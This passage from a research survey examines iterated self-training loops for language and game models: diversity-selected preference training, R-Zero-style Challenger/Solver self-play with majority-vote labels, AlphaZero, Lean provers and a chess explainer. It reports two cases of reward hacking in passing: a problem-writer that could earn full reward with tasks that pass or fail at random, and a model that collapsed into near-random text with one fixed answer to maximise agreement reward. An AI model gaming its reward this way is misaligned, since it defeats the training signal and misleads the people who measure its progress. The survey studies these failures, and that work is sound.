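Qin and colleagues tested directly whether lost variety causes the plateau when samples are filtered with an answer key. They ran six rounds of preference training with Mistral-7B on GSM8K and MATH, and changed how the loop picked its training pairs. Their method, DIVE, first discards answers that lie far from all the others, because selecting for variety alone tended to favor strange, low-quality answers and hurt accuracy. It then builds the training set one answer at a time, always adding the one that makes the set most varied. It can also choose from the samples of all rounds so far.

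In the ordinary loop, the model that drew 50 samples per question ended up with less varied answers than the one that drew ten. Keeping old samples without selecting for variety had no consistent effect, but doing both worked well. The table compares the ordinary loop with the full method at 50 samples per question, each at its most accurate round. Variety is the score for distinct word sequences among correct answers.

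| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

Across the study's measures, DIVE raised variety by 10% to 45% relative to the ordinary loop. Variety declined from round to round in the ordinary loop but held steady or grew with DIVE. Reusing old samples took 60 samples per question over the six rounds, compared with 210 for drawing an equally large pool afresh each round, and the reused pool gave more varied answers. Qin and colleagues infer that variety lost in early rounds is hard to recover later by sampling more.

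Adding variety did not let the loop improve for more rounds. Every version gained 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and two to four on MATH, and typically peaked between rounds four and six. The largest gain in accuracy over the ordinary loop was 1.8 points, on MATH with ten samples per question, from a version that kept old samples without selecting for variety.

This is fairly strong evidence that the shrinking range of wording and methods accompanies the plateau without causing it, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that filtering with the true answers prevented the fall in pass@k at large k, though that finding doesn't explain why the gains stop. Filtering with the true answers seems to preserve the rare right answers even while the model's phrasing narrows.

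The pass@50 scores also show that a filter would still have had correct answers to select. The model solved about 97% of GSM8K test problems within 50 attempts but only 72% on the first, so a filter with the right answers could have added about 25 points. The loop never trains on those test problems, though. Qin and colleagues report that wrong answers to its training problems became rarer over the rounds, which left fewer pairs to learn from. If that is why the gains ran out, new problems would help a loop more than more varied answers to the old ones.

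## Whether a model can set and grade its own harder problems

Since 2025, several research groups have had the model write new problems once the loop has used up its existing ones. The new problems have no answer key, so the model also has to grade its own answers, usually by majority vote. It answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although no outside source has confirmed it. The vote is the amplification step, and training the model to match the pseudo-label is the distillation step.

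### When a vote helps

Take a true-or-false question that a model gets right 60% of the time, with independent attempts. Out of three attempts, at least two are right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for N attempts that are each right with probability p:

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2.

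If a model is right 60% of the time on each independent attempt, the majority answer is right 75.3% of the time with 11 attempts and 98% with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three attempts, 24.7% with 11 and 2% with 101, so more votes make the result worse.

Suppose training copies the majority of 11 attempts perfectly and the loop repeats. A question the model gets right 60% of the time rises to 75% after one round and 97% after two, while one it gets right 40% of the time falls to 25% and then 3%. On a test with equal numbers of both, the model's score stays at 50%, but it now gives the same answer to each question almost every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement with the vote drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not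 that answer is right.

Votes work better on mathematics problems with open answers, where the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of answers, the vote will nearly always be correct given enough attempts. The vote fails when the model makes the same mistake in many attempts.

### R-Zero, step by step

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one base model, a Challenger and a Solver. In each round, the Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers them.

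1. Reinforcement learning trains the Challenger while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new problem ten times, and p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, which is 1 when half the answers agree and 0.2 when nine out of ten agree. A penalty lowers the reward for problems worded like others in the same batch.
2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. The loop keeps a problem only if between three and seven answers match the most common one, which becomes the pseudo-label.
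3. Reinforcement learning trains the Solver on the kept problems. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

The improved Solver then sets the target for the next round's Challenger.

A theoretical motivation for the 50% target is a lower bound on how much a model can still learn from a problem. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly, so it is highest at 50%. But the loop can't check which answers are correct, so it uses how often the Solver's answers agree with each other in place of p.

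### What the 50% target selects

On true-or-false questions, the two quantities diverge widely. The table shows how often a vote of 11 attempts gives the right label, and what reward the Challenger would earn for the question if the Solver answered it very many times.

| Solver's chance of being right | Label right | Challenger's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 75.3% | 0.8 |
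| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 24.7% | 0.8 |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 0.2 |

The reward is highest when the label is as likely to be wrong as right, and it doesn't distinguish questions the Solver usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Open-ended answers reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a question still earns the full reward when half the attempts share one mistake.

The filter in step 2 has a similar effect. Huang, Yu and colleagues point out that it removes problems with very little agreement, which are often ambiguous or impossible. It also removes every problem on which eight or more of the ten answers agree, and those tend to have the most reliable labels.

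The target can also reward bad problems. A question with two possible readings could split the votes evenly and earn as much as a hard one. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an extreme case for programming tasks. A Challenger rewarded for hitting a target solve rate could write a task that passes or fails at random to match that rate, and earn the highest reward whatever the Solver does.

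### Scores and labels over four rounds

Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose 6.49 points, from 42.58 to 49.07. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 5.51 points. Huang, Yu and colleagues also report the smaller model's score after each round and two estimates of how many pseudo-labels were right. Both estimates treat a stronger model's answers as correct.

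| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Labels right, judged by GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | not given |
| Labels right, judged by Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

About 5.5 of the 6.5 points came in the first round. The next two rounds added 0.4 and 0.7. Both gains are within the uncertainty, because the third-round score varies from 49.07 to 49.93 across tables in the same paper.

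Label accuracy fell over the rounds, but the voted labels were still more accurate than the Solver's own answers in the GPT-4o check, which covered 200 problems from each round. The base model, which entered the first round, solved 48% of that round's problems by itself, while the vote was 79% accurate, a lead of 31 points. The Solver that entered the second round solved 53% of that round's problems, and the vote led by 16 points. In the third round, the vote led by 18 points. This generation-verification gap shrank by nearly half after one round but was still large when the gains had almost stopped.

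The Solver made up little of that lead. Training raised its accuracy by 11 points on the first round's problems, lowered it by 1.5 on the second round's and raised it by 5.5 on the third round's. With 200 problems in each set, only the 11-point gain is clearly larger than chance.

Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model declined while training on the second round's labels, 53.4% of which were right. Their 4-billion-parameter model still improved in the third round, with 48.8% right, and declined in the fourth, with 42.2% right. No single level of accuracy therefore marks the point where the loop fails. Using the smaller model's first-round accuracy, 70.6%, would exaggerate the difference between the models, because its decline began only after that round. The researchers suspect that training only on self-written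 data also reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases.

The loop did worse when the same model set the problems and judged the answers. Its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell in each of the next three, and only 32.6% of its labels were right by the third round. Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model being overconfident when it judges answers to its own problems.

### Repetition and R-Diverse

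In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to its starting score. The 8-billion-parameter model dropped to 53.1, still about four points above its starting score.

They trace the decline to repetition that R-Zero's penalty does not detect. GPT-4o compared each new problem with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it called duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. They instructed GPT-4o to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same technique, and to answer "duplicate" when unsure, so the rise is more informative than the level. R-Zero's penalty compares a problem only with others in the same batch, so the Challenger can return without penalty to a topic that earned high rewards two rounds earlier. The penalty also compares wording,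 so two puzzles that need the same technique can pass as different if one asks for the numbers of chickens and rabbits given their heads and legs, and the other asks for the numbers of cars and motorcycles given the total vehicles and wheels.

R-Diverse adds two mechanisms, one for each weakness.

The first is a memory of all the usable problems from earlier rounds. It penalises a new problem for resembling its closest match in the memory and for resembling the memory as a whole. Similarity is at most 1, for two problems that the measure can't tell apart. If m is the similarity to the closest match and a is the average similarity to everything stored, the penalty is

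½ · max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, a − 0.25).

In R-Diverse, a problem with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest earlier match (m) and an average similarity of 0.35 to earlier problems (a) loses 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second. This total penalty of 0.25 would halve the highest difficulty reward, which is 0.5. The average matters because a problem can differ from each earlier one and still belong to a topic that many of them cover. Problems from the memory of earlier problems also make up 30% of the Solver's training set, to stop it forgetting what it practised before.

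The other mechanism measures how similar two problems are by comparing code that would solve them. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a short Python function to solve each problem, with neutral names such as x and n1 in place of chickens and legs. A second model converts each function into a vector, and the similarity between two problems is the similarity between their vectors. The chicken puzzle and the car puzzle produce nearly the same function, so the penalty now applies to them.

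| Mathematics score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse, 4 billion parameters | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |
| R-Diverse, 8 billion parameters | 49.18 | 54.18 | 54.70 | 55.40 | 55.95 | 56.46 |

After a large first gain, the smaller model gained 0.6 to 1.1 points per round and the larger one 0.5 to 0.7, and these gains showed no sign of shrinking. The smaller model finished at 49.9 when its loop lacked the penalty for resembling past problems, and at 50.5 when it lacked the comparison by skill.

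The steady improvement depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the seven are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and the smaller model's score on one of them jumped from 6.3% to 16.0% in the fourth round. Without the two AIME sets, its average score after each round was 64.3, 65.9, 66.4, 65.6 and 67.6, which is still a rise overall but with a dip in round four. Each round is also short, with only 15 training updates for the Solver, or 75 over the whole run.

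R-Diverse still took its labels from a majority vote of the Solver's answers, and the Challenger's target was still 50% agreement. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver's accuracy on each new batch of problems was 47% to 51% in all five rounds, so the problems kept getting harder as the Solver improved.

### Practising on past mistakes

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, ran a loop of this type, DiagEvo, for seven rounds. They changed both the problems and the grading. A small outside model compares a failed solution with one that matched the vote and records the cause of the failure in general terms. In one example, two solutions to log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 both reach x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checks that x is greater than 5. The recorded cause is a missing check of the conditions, and the Challenger then writes new problems that require such checks.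 A cause stays on the list until the Solver's answers to problems about it agree at least 70% of the time. These answers can agree and still be wrong, so the list could also drop a mistake that the Solver makes consistently.

For grading, they added a condition to R-Zero's filter that requires the most common answer to get at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. A vote of five to three passes, but five to four fails. This removes close votes, but a mistake shared by most attempts still passes.

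The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 63.4% to 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks by round five, then slipped to 72.0% and 71.4%. With the stricter filter but no record of mistakes, the loop peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. (These scores aren't comparable with those of R-Zero and R-Diverse, which include the AIME problems.)

Wei and colleagues also checked the pseudo-labels against human-verified answers, which are firmer evidence than another model's judgment. Without the record of mistakes or the stricter filter, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round problems, the Solver's vote was correct 72% of the time when it was trained with the record of mistakes, and 75% when the stricter filter was added. Better-chosen problems therefore also improved the labels, and by more than the filter did.

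### Other sources of problems and answers

Some loops add a small amount of human-written material. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that the variety of R-Zero's problems, measured by word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again only because the problems had become much longer. In their own loop, R-Few, the Challenger sees up to five human-written problems before it writes a new one, and the Solver also trains on human-written problems with their answers. With 5% of 232,000 human examples, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on all the examples. R-Few also plateaued later than R-Zero. Because the human examples supply both problems and reliable answers, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

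*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) identifies another fault in the 50% target, which is that the difficulty it rewards changes as the Solver improves. Suppose the Solver's ability is 5 and the Challenger writes problems of difficulty 5.5. These are too hard, so training pushes the Challenger towards easier ones. If the Solver then improves to 6, the old problems become too easy, and the Challenger has been trained in the wrong direction. When Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero, the fourth Challenger's problems were easier than the third's for every Solver, and the fifth's were harder again. They instead train the problem-writer on fixed difficulty levels and have it write questions about source documents. A copy of the Solver that can read the document votes on the answer, and the Solver learns to answer without the document. The voter has information the learner lacks, so its advantage doesn't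 depend on agreement among the learner's own answers.

Several other designs change the writing or the grading without reporting a comparable curve over rounds.

- *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stops training the Challenger but still labels problems by combining the Solver's own answers.
- *J-Zero* (2026) replaces the vote with a Judge model and rewards the Challenger for problems on which the Solver scores badly. A problem whose right answers the Judge marks down would presumably earn just as much.
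- *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) votes when no checker is available. On one of its tasks a 3-billion-parameter model reached 94.8% after self-play, but 82.6% when the reward covered only the answer's format.
- Absolute Zero (2025) has the model write programming tasks and runs the code to get the answer. Li, He and colleagues list its 4-billion-parameter model at 46.4 on their mathematics average, below R-Zero's 49.1, though it practised on code and not on mathematics.

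Provers that write their own conjectures, as in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), have an exact checker and avoid voting altogether.

### The supply of problems or the grading

The most direct evidence against grading by majority vote comes from a study in which the model did not write its own problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on fixed problem sets, with agreement with the majority of 32 answers as the only reward. On two of the three sets, it did about as well as a version trained with true answers. On the third, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, it kept pace at first but peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the version trained with true answers continued to improve. Both versions used the same problems, so the grading must have made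 the difference. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned full reward because its answers all agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues took a new vote at every training step, so the model could raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. R-Zero fixes the labels before each round of Solver training, so the Solver cannot raise its reward this way within a round. In other settings, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that long training on majority votes damaged most of the models it tested, and only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable.

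But label quality doesn't have to fall. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a loop that works through a fixed set of unlabelled problems, starting with the easy ones. The loop's pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds, which suggests that labels in R-Zero deteriorate largely because the problems get harder faster than the Solver improves.

Loops that write their own problems seem to run out of different problems before their grading fails. R-Diverse used the same kind of vote as R-Zero and kept improving through the two rounds in which R-Zero lost nearly everything it had gained, so the vote alone can't have ended R-Zero's gains in round three. Wei and colleagues' results suggest the same. Removing the record of mistakes lowered their loop's score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 for removing the stricter vote.

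Grading is probably the next limit, though the evidence for this is weaker. DiagEvo had a better supply of problems and a stricter vote, but its performance still peaked at round five, when a quarter of that round's labels were wrong. A Challenger that keeps finding new problems at the edge of the Solver's ability will keep finding ones that split the Solver's votes, however varied they are. This could be tested by rerunning R-Diverse for ten or more rounds, once with its own votes and once with answers from a much stronger model. Any gap between the two runs would show how much performance is lost to self-grading.

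## Whether an exact outside check keeps the gains coming

A vote among the model's own answers gives the wrong result when the model keeps making the same mistake. The rules of a board game avoid this problem because they determine who won. Some of the longest runs of useful rounds have been in games, and most of those runs used expert iteration.

### Expert iteration in Hex

In each round of Anthony and colleagues' Hex loop, the current network plays games against itself, and the researchers take one position from each. A search guided by that network analyses the positions. The next network learns from the search results and then guides the search in the following round.

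A guided search had a 97% win rate against an unguided one, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a 56% win rate against the version with the original number, a lead of about 42 points. If every doubling added that much, the unguided search would need more than 14 doublings to match the guided one.

In one version, Anthony and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 243,000 new positions and a network trained from scratch. The network improved in each round, with little variation between five repeated runs. A second version created a tenth as many positions per round and reused old ones, so the network could guide a better search sooner. This version learned considerably faster for the same amount of computation. Keeping all the old positions worked slightly better than keeping only the latest 243,000.

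A longer run added about 7.4 million positions and a network that also estimated who would win. Later networks in that run, playing without search, comfortably beat network-guided searches from earlier in training. The distilled model had therefore overtaken earlier amplified systems, which is the kind of accumulation IDA needs. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex, a former champion program, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations. Its training curve was still rising when the researchers stopped.

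### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently and ran it with about 100,000 times as much computation. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a Go position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. The search uses both to choose a move. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result, π is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Suppose the network gives two moves a 50% chance each, and the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on the first. The network then learns to give the first move 75%, and the next search starts from there. The rules of the game enter through z, which doesn't depend on what the network believes.

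AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network at the end of its round. The new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of their games, a lead of about 35 Elo points. With this rule, a bad round wastes time but doesn't weaken the program that generates the next games.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed that test. Their program, AlphaZero, updates a single network continually and always generates its games with the latest version. Anthony and colleagues had also found such tests unnecessary in Hex. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from random play in 700,000 training steps each, with nearly the same settings for each game.

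### Where the game curves flatten

AlphaZero overtook a champion program early in its training for each game, with hundreds of thousands of steps left. Its final matches show roughly how much those steps added.

| Game | Steps to overtake a champion program | Final match of 100 games | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 300,000, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | About 100 |
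| Shogi | 110,000, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | About 400 |
| Go | 165,000, against AlphaGo Lee | 60 wins, 40 losses against three-day AlphaGo Zero | About 70 |

In chess, AlphaZero went from random play to Stockfish's level in about four hours, and the remaining 400,000 training steps put it only about 100 Elo points ahead. The comparison is rough because the programs had one second per move in test games during training and one minute in the match. But AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so its lead at one second was probably smaller.

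Part of the flattening comes from chess itself. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale, and many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. So a program can improve a lot and still score little better against a strong opponent. Shogi has few draws, and AlphaZero's lead there was about four times as large as in chess.

In Go, AlphaZero's level was well below what the method could reach. DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) describes a three-day AlphaGo Zero run that beat AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, by 100 games to none. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185. Because both the network and the training time changed, comparing the two runs doesn't separate their effects.

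After those 40 days, searching for a few seconds per move still added 2,130 points to the final network's rating, which was only 3,055 without search. The network had never come close to learning everything the search could find. In the terms used for language models, the gap stayed wide and the distillation error was equally large. The loop could still improve because a slightly better network also made the search better.

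A network that copies more accurately therefore helps a great deal. DeepMind changed only the distillation step, training different network designs on the same games. A residual network, which adds shortcuts between layers, gained more than 600 Elo points over an older design, and combining the move predictions and result estimates in one network added about another 600.

### Why games suit long loops

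The loops on MATH reused the same 7,500 problems in every round. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and each game contained new positions that researchers didn't have to write.

Self-play in Go also adjusts its own difficulty, because the opponent improves along with the program. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games, and the rules score every game correctly. R-Zero's 50% target, by contrast, favours problems with unreliable labels.

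A program that practises only against itself could learn to exploit its own weaknesses. Anthony and colleagues argue that search prevents this in expert iteration because it considers several replies to each move, not just the one the current opponent would make. In their experiments, expert iteration learned faster than reinforcement learning without search and showed no sign of instability.

### Formal proofs

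In mathematics, proofs written in a language such as Lean get a comparable check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a lucky answer with bad reasoning can't pass. But someone has to write the statements to prove, which is slow work.

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used expert iteration to adapt a prover from competition problems to undergraduate optimisation, the mathematics of finding a function's best value. Their starting model, which has 7 billion parameters, suggests one proof step at a time, and a search explores the suggestions. In each round, the model attempted statements from Lean's main library, two textbooks and about 7,000 translated problems, then trained on the proofs it completed.

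On 400 optimisation problems, two rounds raised pass@1 from 13.25% to 28.75% and pass@32 from 32% to 50%. The rise in pass@32 means the model didn't just become more reliable on problems it could already solve within 32 attempts. The new statements and textbook proofs also brought in outside information, so the result doesn't count against the information argument. The first round gave the largest gain. Li and colleagues explain that early rounds quickly improve performance on easy and moderate problems, leaving long proofs with little room for error.

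They also found that a valid proof can be poor training data. When they trained the starting model directly on textbook proofs, it got worse at proving theorems. It learned to suggest steps in the textbooks' style, which Lean accepted but which didn't help the search.

Some valid steps lead to a dead end. Take positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ, and the claim that

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0.

A prover may split off Σvᵢ, which is obviously positive, and try to show that the rest is at least zero. Lean accepts the split, but the rest can be negative, as when there is only one pair and both numbers are 1, which gives −1. Li and colleagues therefore added preference training, which taught the model to favour steps from completed proofs over steps that had failed or led nowhere. This raised pass@1 to 37.75% and pass@32 to 55.25%, so using the search results better brought further gains after expert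 iteration had slowed.

### Four rounds of rewriting proofs

A proof checker can also support loops with a goal other than finding a proof. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite valid Lean proofs so that they had fewer steps, named fewer outside theorems, or split into more independent parts. In each round, the model wrote several versions of every proof, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and a program scored the rest. The model then learned from pairs of better and worse versions, including some from earlier rounds.

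The table gives the average improvement over the original proof on unseen theorems when the model makes 16 attempts and keeps the best. In the first row, 0.33 means proofs were a third of a step shorter on average. Before training, the model already had extra help, such as relevant theorems and a plain-language account of the proof.

| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
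|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| More parts | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer named theorems | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | Not run |

Ahuja and colleagues designed the mixture of old and new examples to allow "monotonic improvement over many rounds", but every score fell before the loop ended. They interpret this as saturation, meaning that once the model has learned the most common ways to improve a proof, later rounds produce few new ones and concentrate on narrower or noisier examples. The theorems also came from a fixed set of projects, so the loop couldn't move to new material.

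Lean kept invalid proofs from counting as good examples, but it didn't stop the model from writing more of them. When the goal was to name fewer theorems, the share of proofs for which the model produced a valid rewrite fell from 75.4% before training to 41.7% after the first round and 36.8% after the third. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to bolder edits, which improve a proof more when they work but fail more often. That trade was reasonable in the second round, when the share of proofs the model improved rose to 10.6%, but by the third round that share had dropped to 6.9%.

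The scores are only proxies for proof quality. A proof that calls one of Lean's automatic tactics may name no theorems yet rely on many internally. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not ask the libraries' maintainers whether they preferred the rewritten proofs.

### New conjectures for a stalled prover

If a loop slows because it has proved the statements within its reach, new statements should help. In *STP*, a self-play theorem prover, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one model as both a conjecturer and a prover. The conjecturer writes new statements based on theorems it already has, and the prover tries to prove both those and a fixed collection of existing statements. The conjecturer then trains on statements that the prover proved in only a small share of its attempts, so the conjectures become harder as the prover improves.

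This resembles R-Zero, but with a proof checker in place of the vote. Even when the prover solves a conjecture only one time in ten, the checker guarantees that the proof it finds is correct, which a vote could not do.

Dong and Ma's system proved more than a quarter of LeanWorkbook, a large set of competition-style statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier work using expert iteration. The earlier work used a different model and a different amount of computation, so the doubling doesn't come from the conjectures alone. But it suggests that a fixed stock of statements had been holding provers back.

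A conjecturer can also fail if it keeps writing true but uninteresting variations on a fact that is slightly difficult for the prover. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving, so the system needs another rule to keep its conjectures varied and close to the mathematics people care about.

### Thousands of short rounds with an answer key

Reinforcement learning with an answer key can be seen as filtered self-training with very short rounds. The model answers a batch of problems, a program checks the answers against the key, and training adjusts the model slightly before the next batch. Developers often run thousands of these steps, which makes this method the closest thing in language models to the long training loops used for games. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems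 they could already solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and 128 at each of 500 MATH problems.

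| Solved by | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Only the original | 4 | 18 |
| Only the trained model | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

Pass@k at these numbers of attempts therefore fell from 76.7% to 63.3% on AIME and from 96.0% to 93.4% on MATH. The AIME drop is a difference of only four problems. Lucky guesses could also have affected the AIME result, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working behind a selection of rare correct answers and found most of it sound, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

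Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy of itself, and occasionally replaced that copy with the current model so that training could continue. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

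Both results may be right, because the models started with different strengths on different problems. In *ProRL*, the gains at large numbers of attempts were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak, and small or absent on mathematics, where it was already strong. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on mathematics, which their starting models had practised a great deal. Logic puzzles also resemble board games in that a program can generate as many as needed and check every answer.

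In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) later trained models on families of programming problems that the starting model never solved (its pass@k was zero). A pass-or-fail reward is useless at that point because every attempt fails, so they began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then rose steeply. Nguyen's result, mentioned earlier, also supports the case for continued gains, since concentrating on problems that the original model seldom solved raised pass@k.

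These experiments strongly suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, although ordinary training on mathematics problems still seems mostly to fail at this. Success seems to depend more on the choice of problems and how detailed the reward is than on the number of training steps.

### Seven rounds of chess explanations

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) ran a seven-round loop on a language model. Their model, QUEEN, has about 4 billion parameters and connects a general language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level without search. Leela can't explain its moves, so the researchers first taught the language model to read the position from Leela's internal signals, then trained it to imitate several thousand explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol.

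Each round began with about 400,000 positions. QUEEN suggested three moves for a position and analysed the position that followed each of them, and the chess program Stockfish checked the moves. If QUEEN made a mistake in one of the new positions, the loop restarted from that position, and it continued this way until it found a position where QUEEN could handle all three continuations. Another language model then combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. QUEEN trained on this explanation if its line of play was better than the one QUEEN had first suggested.

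This procedure finds positions that QUEEN can't yet evaluate directly, though it can evaluate the positions one move later. QUEEN can therefore learn from the combined analysis. Similarly, the 2018 IDA experiment built answers about longer shuffles from answers about shorter ones.

The table gives ratings after each round. The second version began with explanations built from templates and Stockfish's older hand-written scoring rules instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations.

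| Rating | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |
| Template version | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 | | | | |

The 915-point rise is far larger than any plausible error. The individual steps are much less certain because each rating comes from 32 games. Even if the opponents were perfectly matched and no games were drawn, chance would shift a rating by about 60 points either way, and the difference between two ratings by nearly 90. The 105-point fall in round five could be noise, and so could some of the recovery after it.

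QUEEN's gains probably shrank. They averaged 188 points over the first three rounds and 88 over the last four. The template version gained 317, 44 and 21 points in its three rounds, which looks much more like the short loops on mathematics. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the template version's path as similar to QUEEN's, but QUEEN gained 564 points over the same three rounds and was still climbing steadily. The template version started higher and may have used up the easiest gains sooner.

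QUEEN also had a lot of outside help. Stockfish supplied its own best move when all three of QUEEN's were bad, and Leela, which remains stronger than QUEEN, was part of the model throughout. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to express in words what Leela already represented. To test whether QUEEN was just copying Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues looked at positions with at least five good moves and found that the two chose differently in 53.8% of them. But a different choice among roughly equal moves is weak evidence about where QUEEN's strength comes from.

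### Text that the checker can't read

An exact check prevents the fall in label accuracy seen in R-Zero, but the proof loops still slowed or declined without any wrong labels. Similarly, true answers protected rare solutions in filtered self-training but did not prevent the plateau. A check also protects only the part of a language model's answer that it examines, which is often small.

Stockfish checked QUEEN's moves but not the reasons it gave for them. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly and avoided inventing things. QUEEN scored 2.76, GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30. The judge may favour its own style, but that would not as easily explain Gemini's lead over QUEEN. QUEEN played far better than both, at 2697 against 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini. Bhaskar and colleagues raise the possibility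 that QUEEN's invented tactical ideas pass from one round to the next, because the step that combines the analyses keeps whatever they contain. They report the explanation score only for the finished model, so it isn't known whether the explanations got worse as the moves got better.

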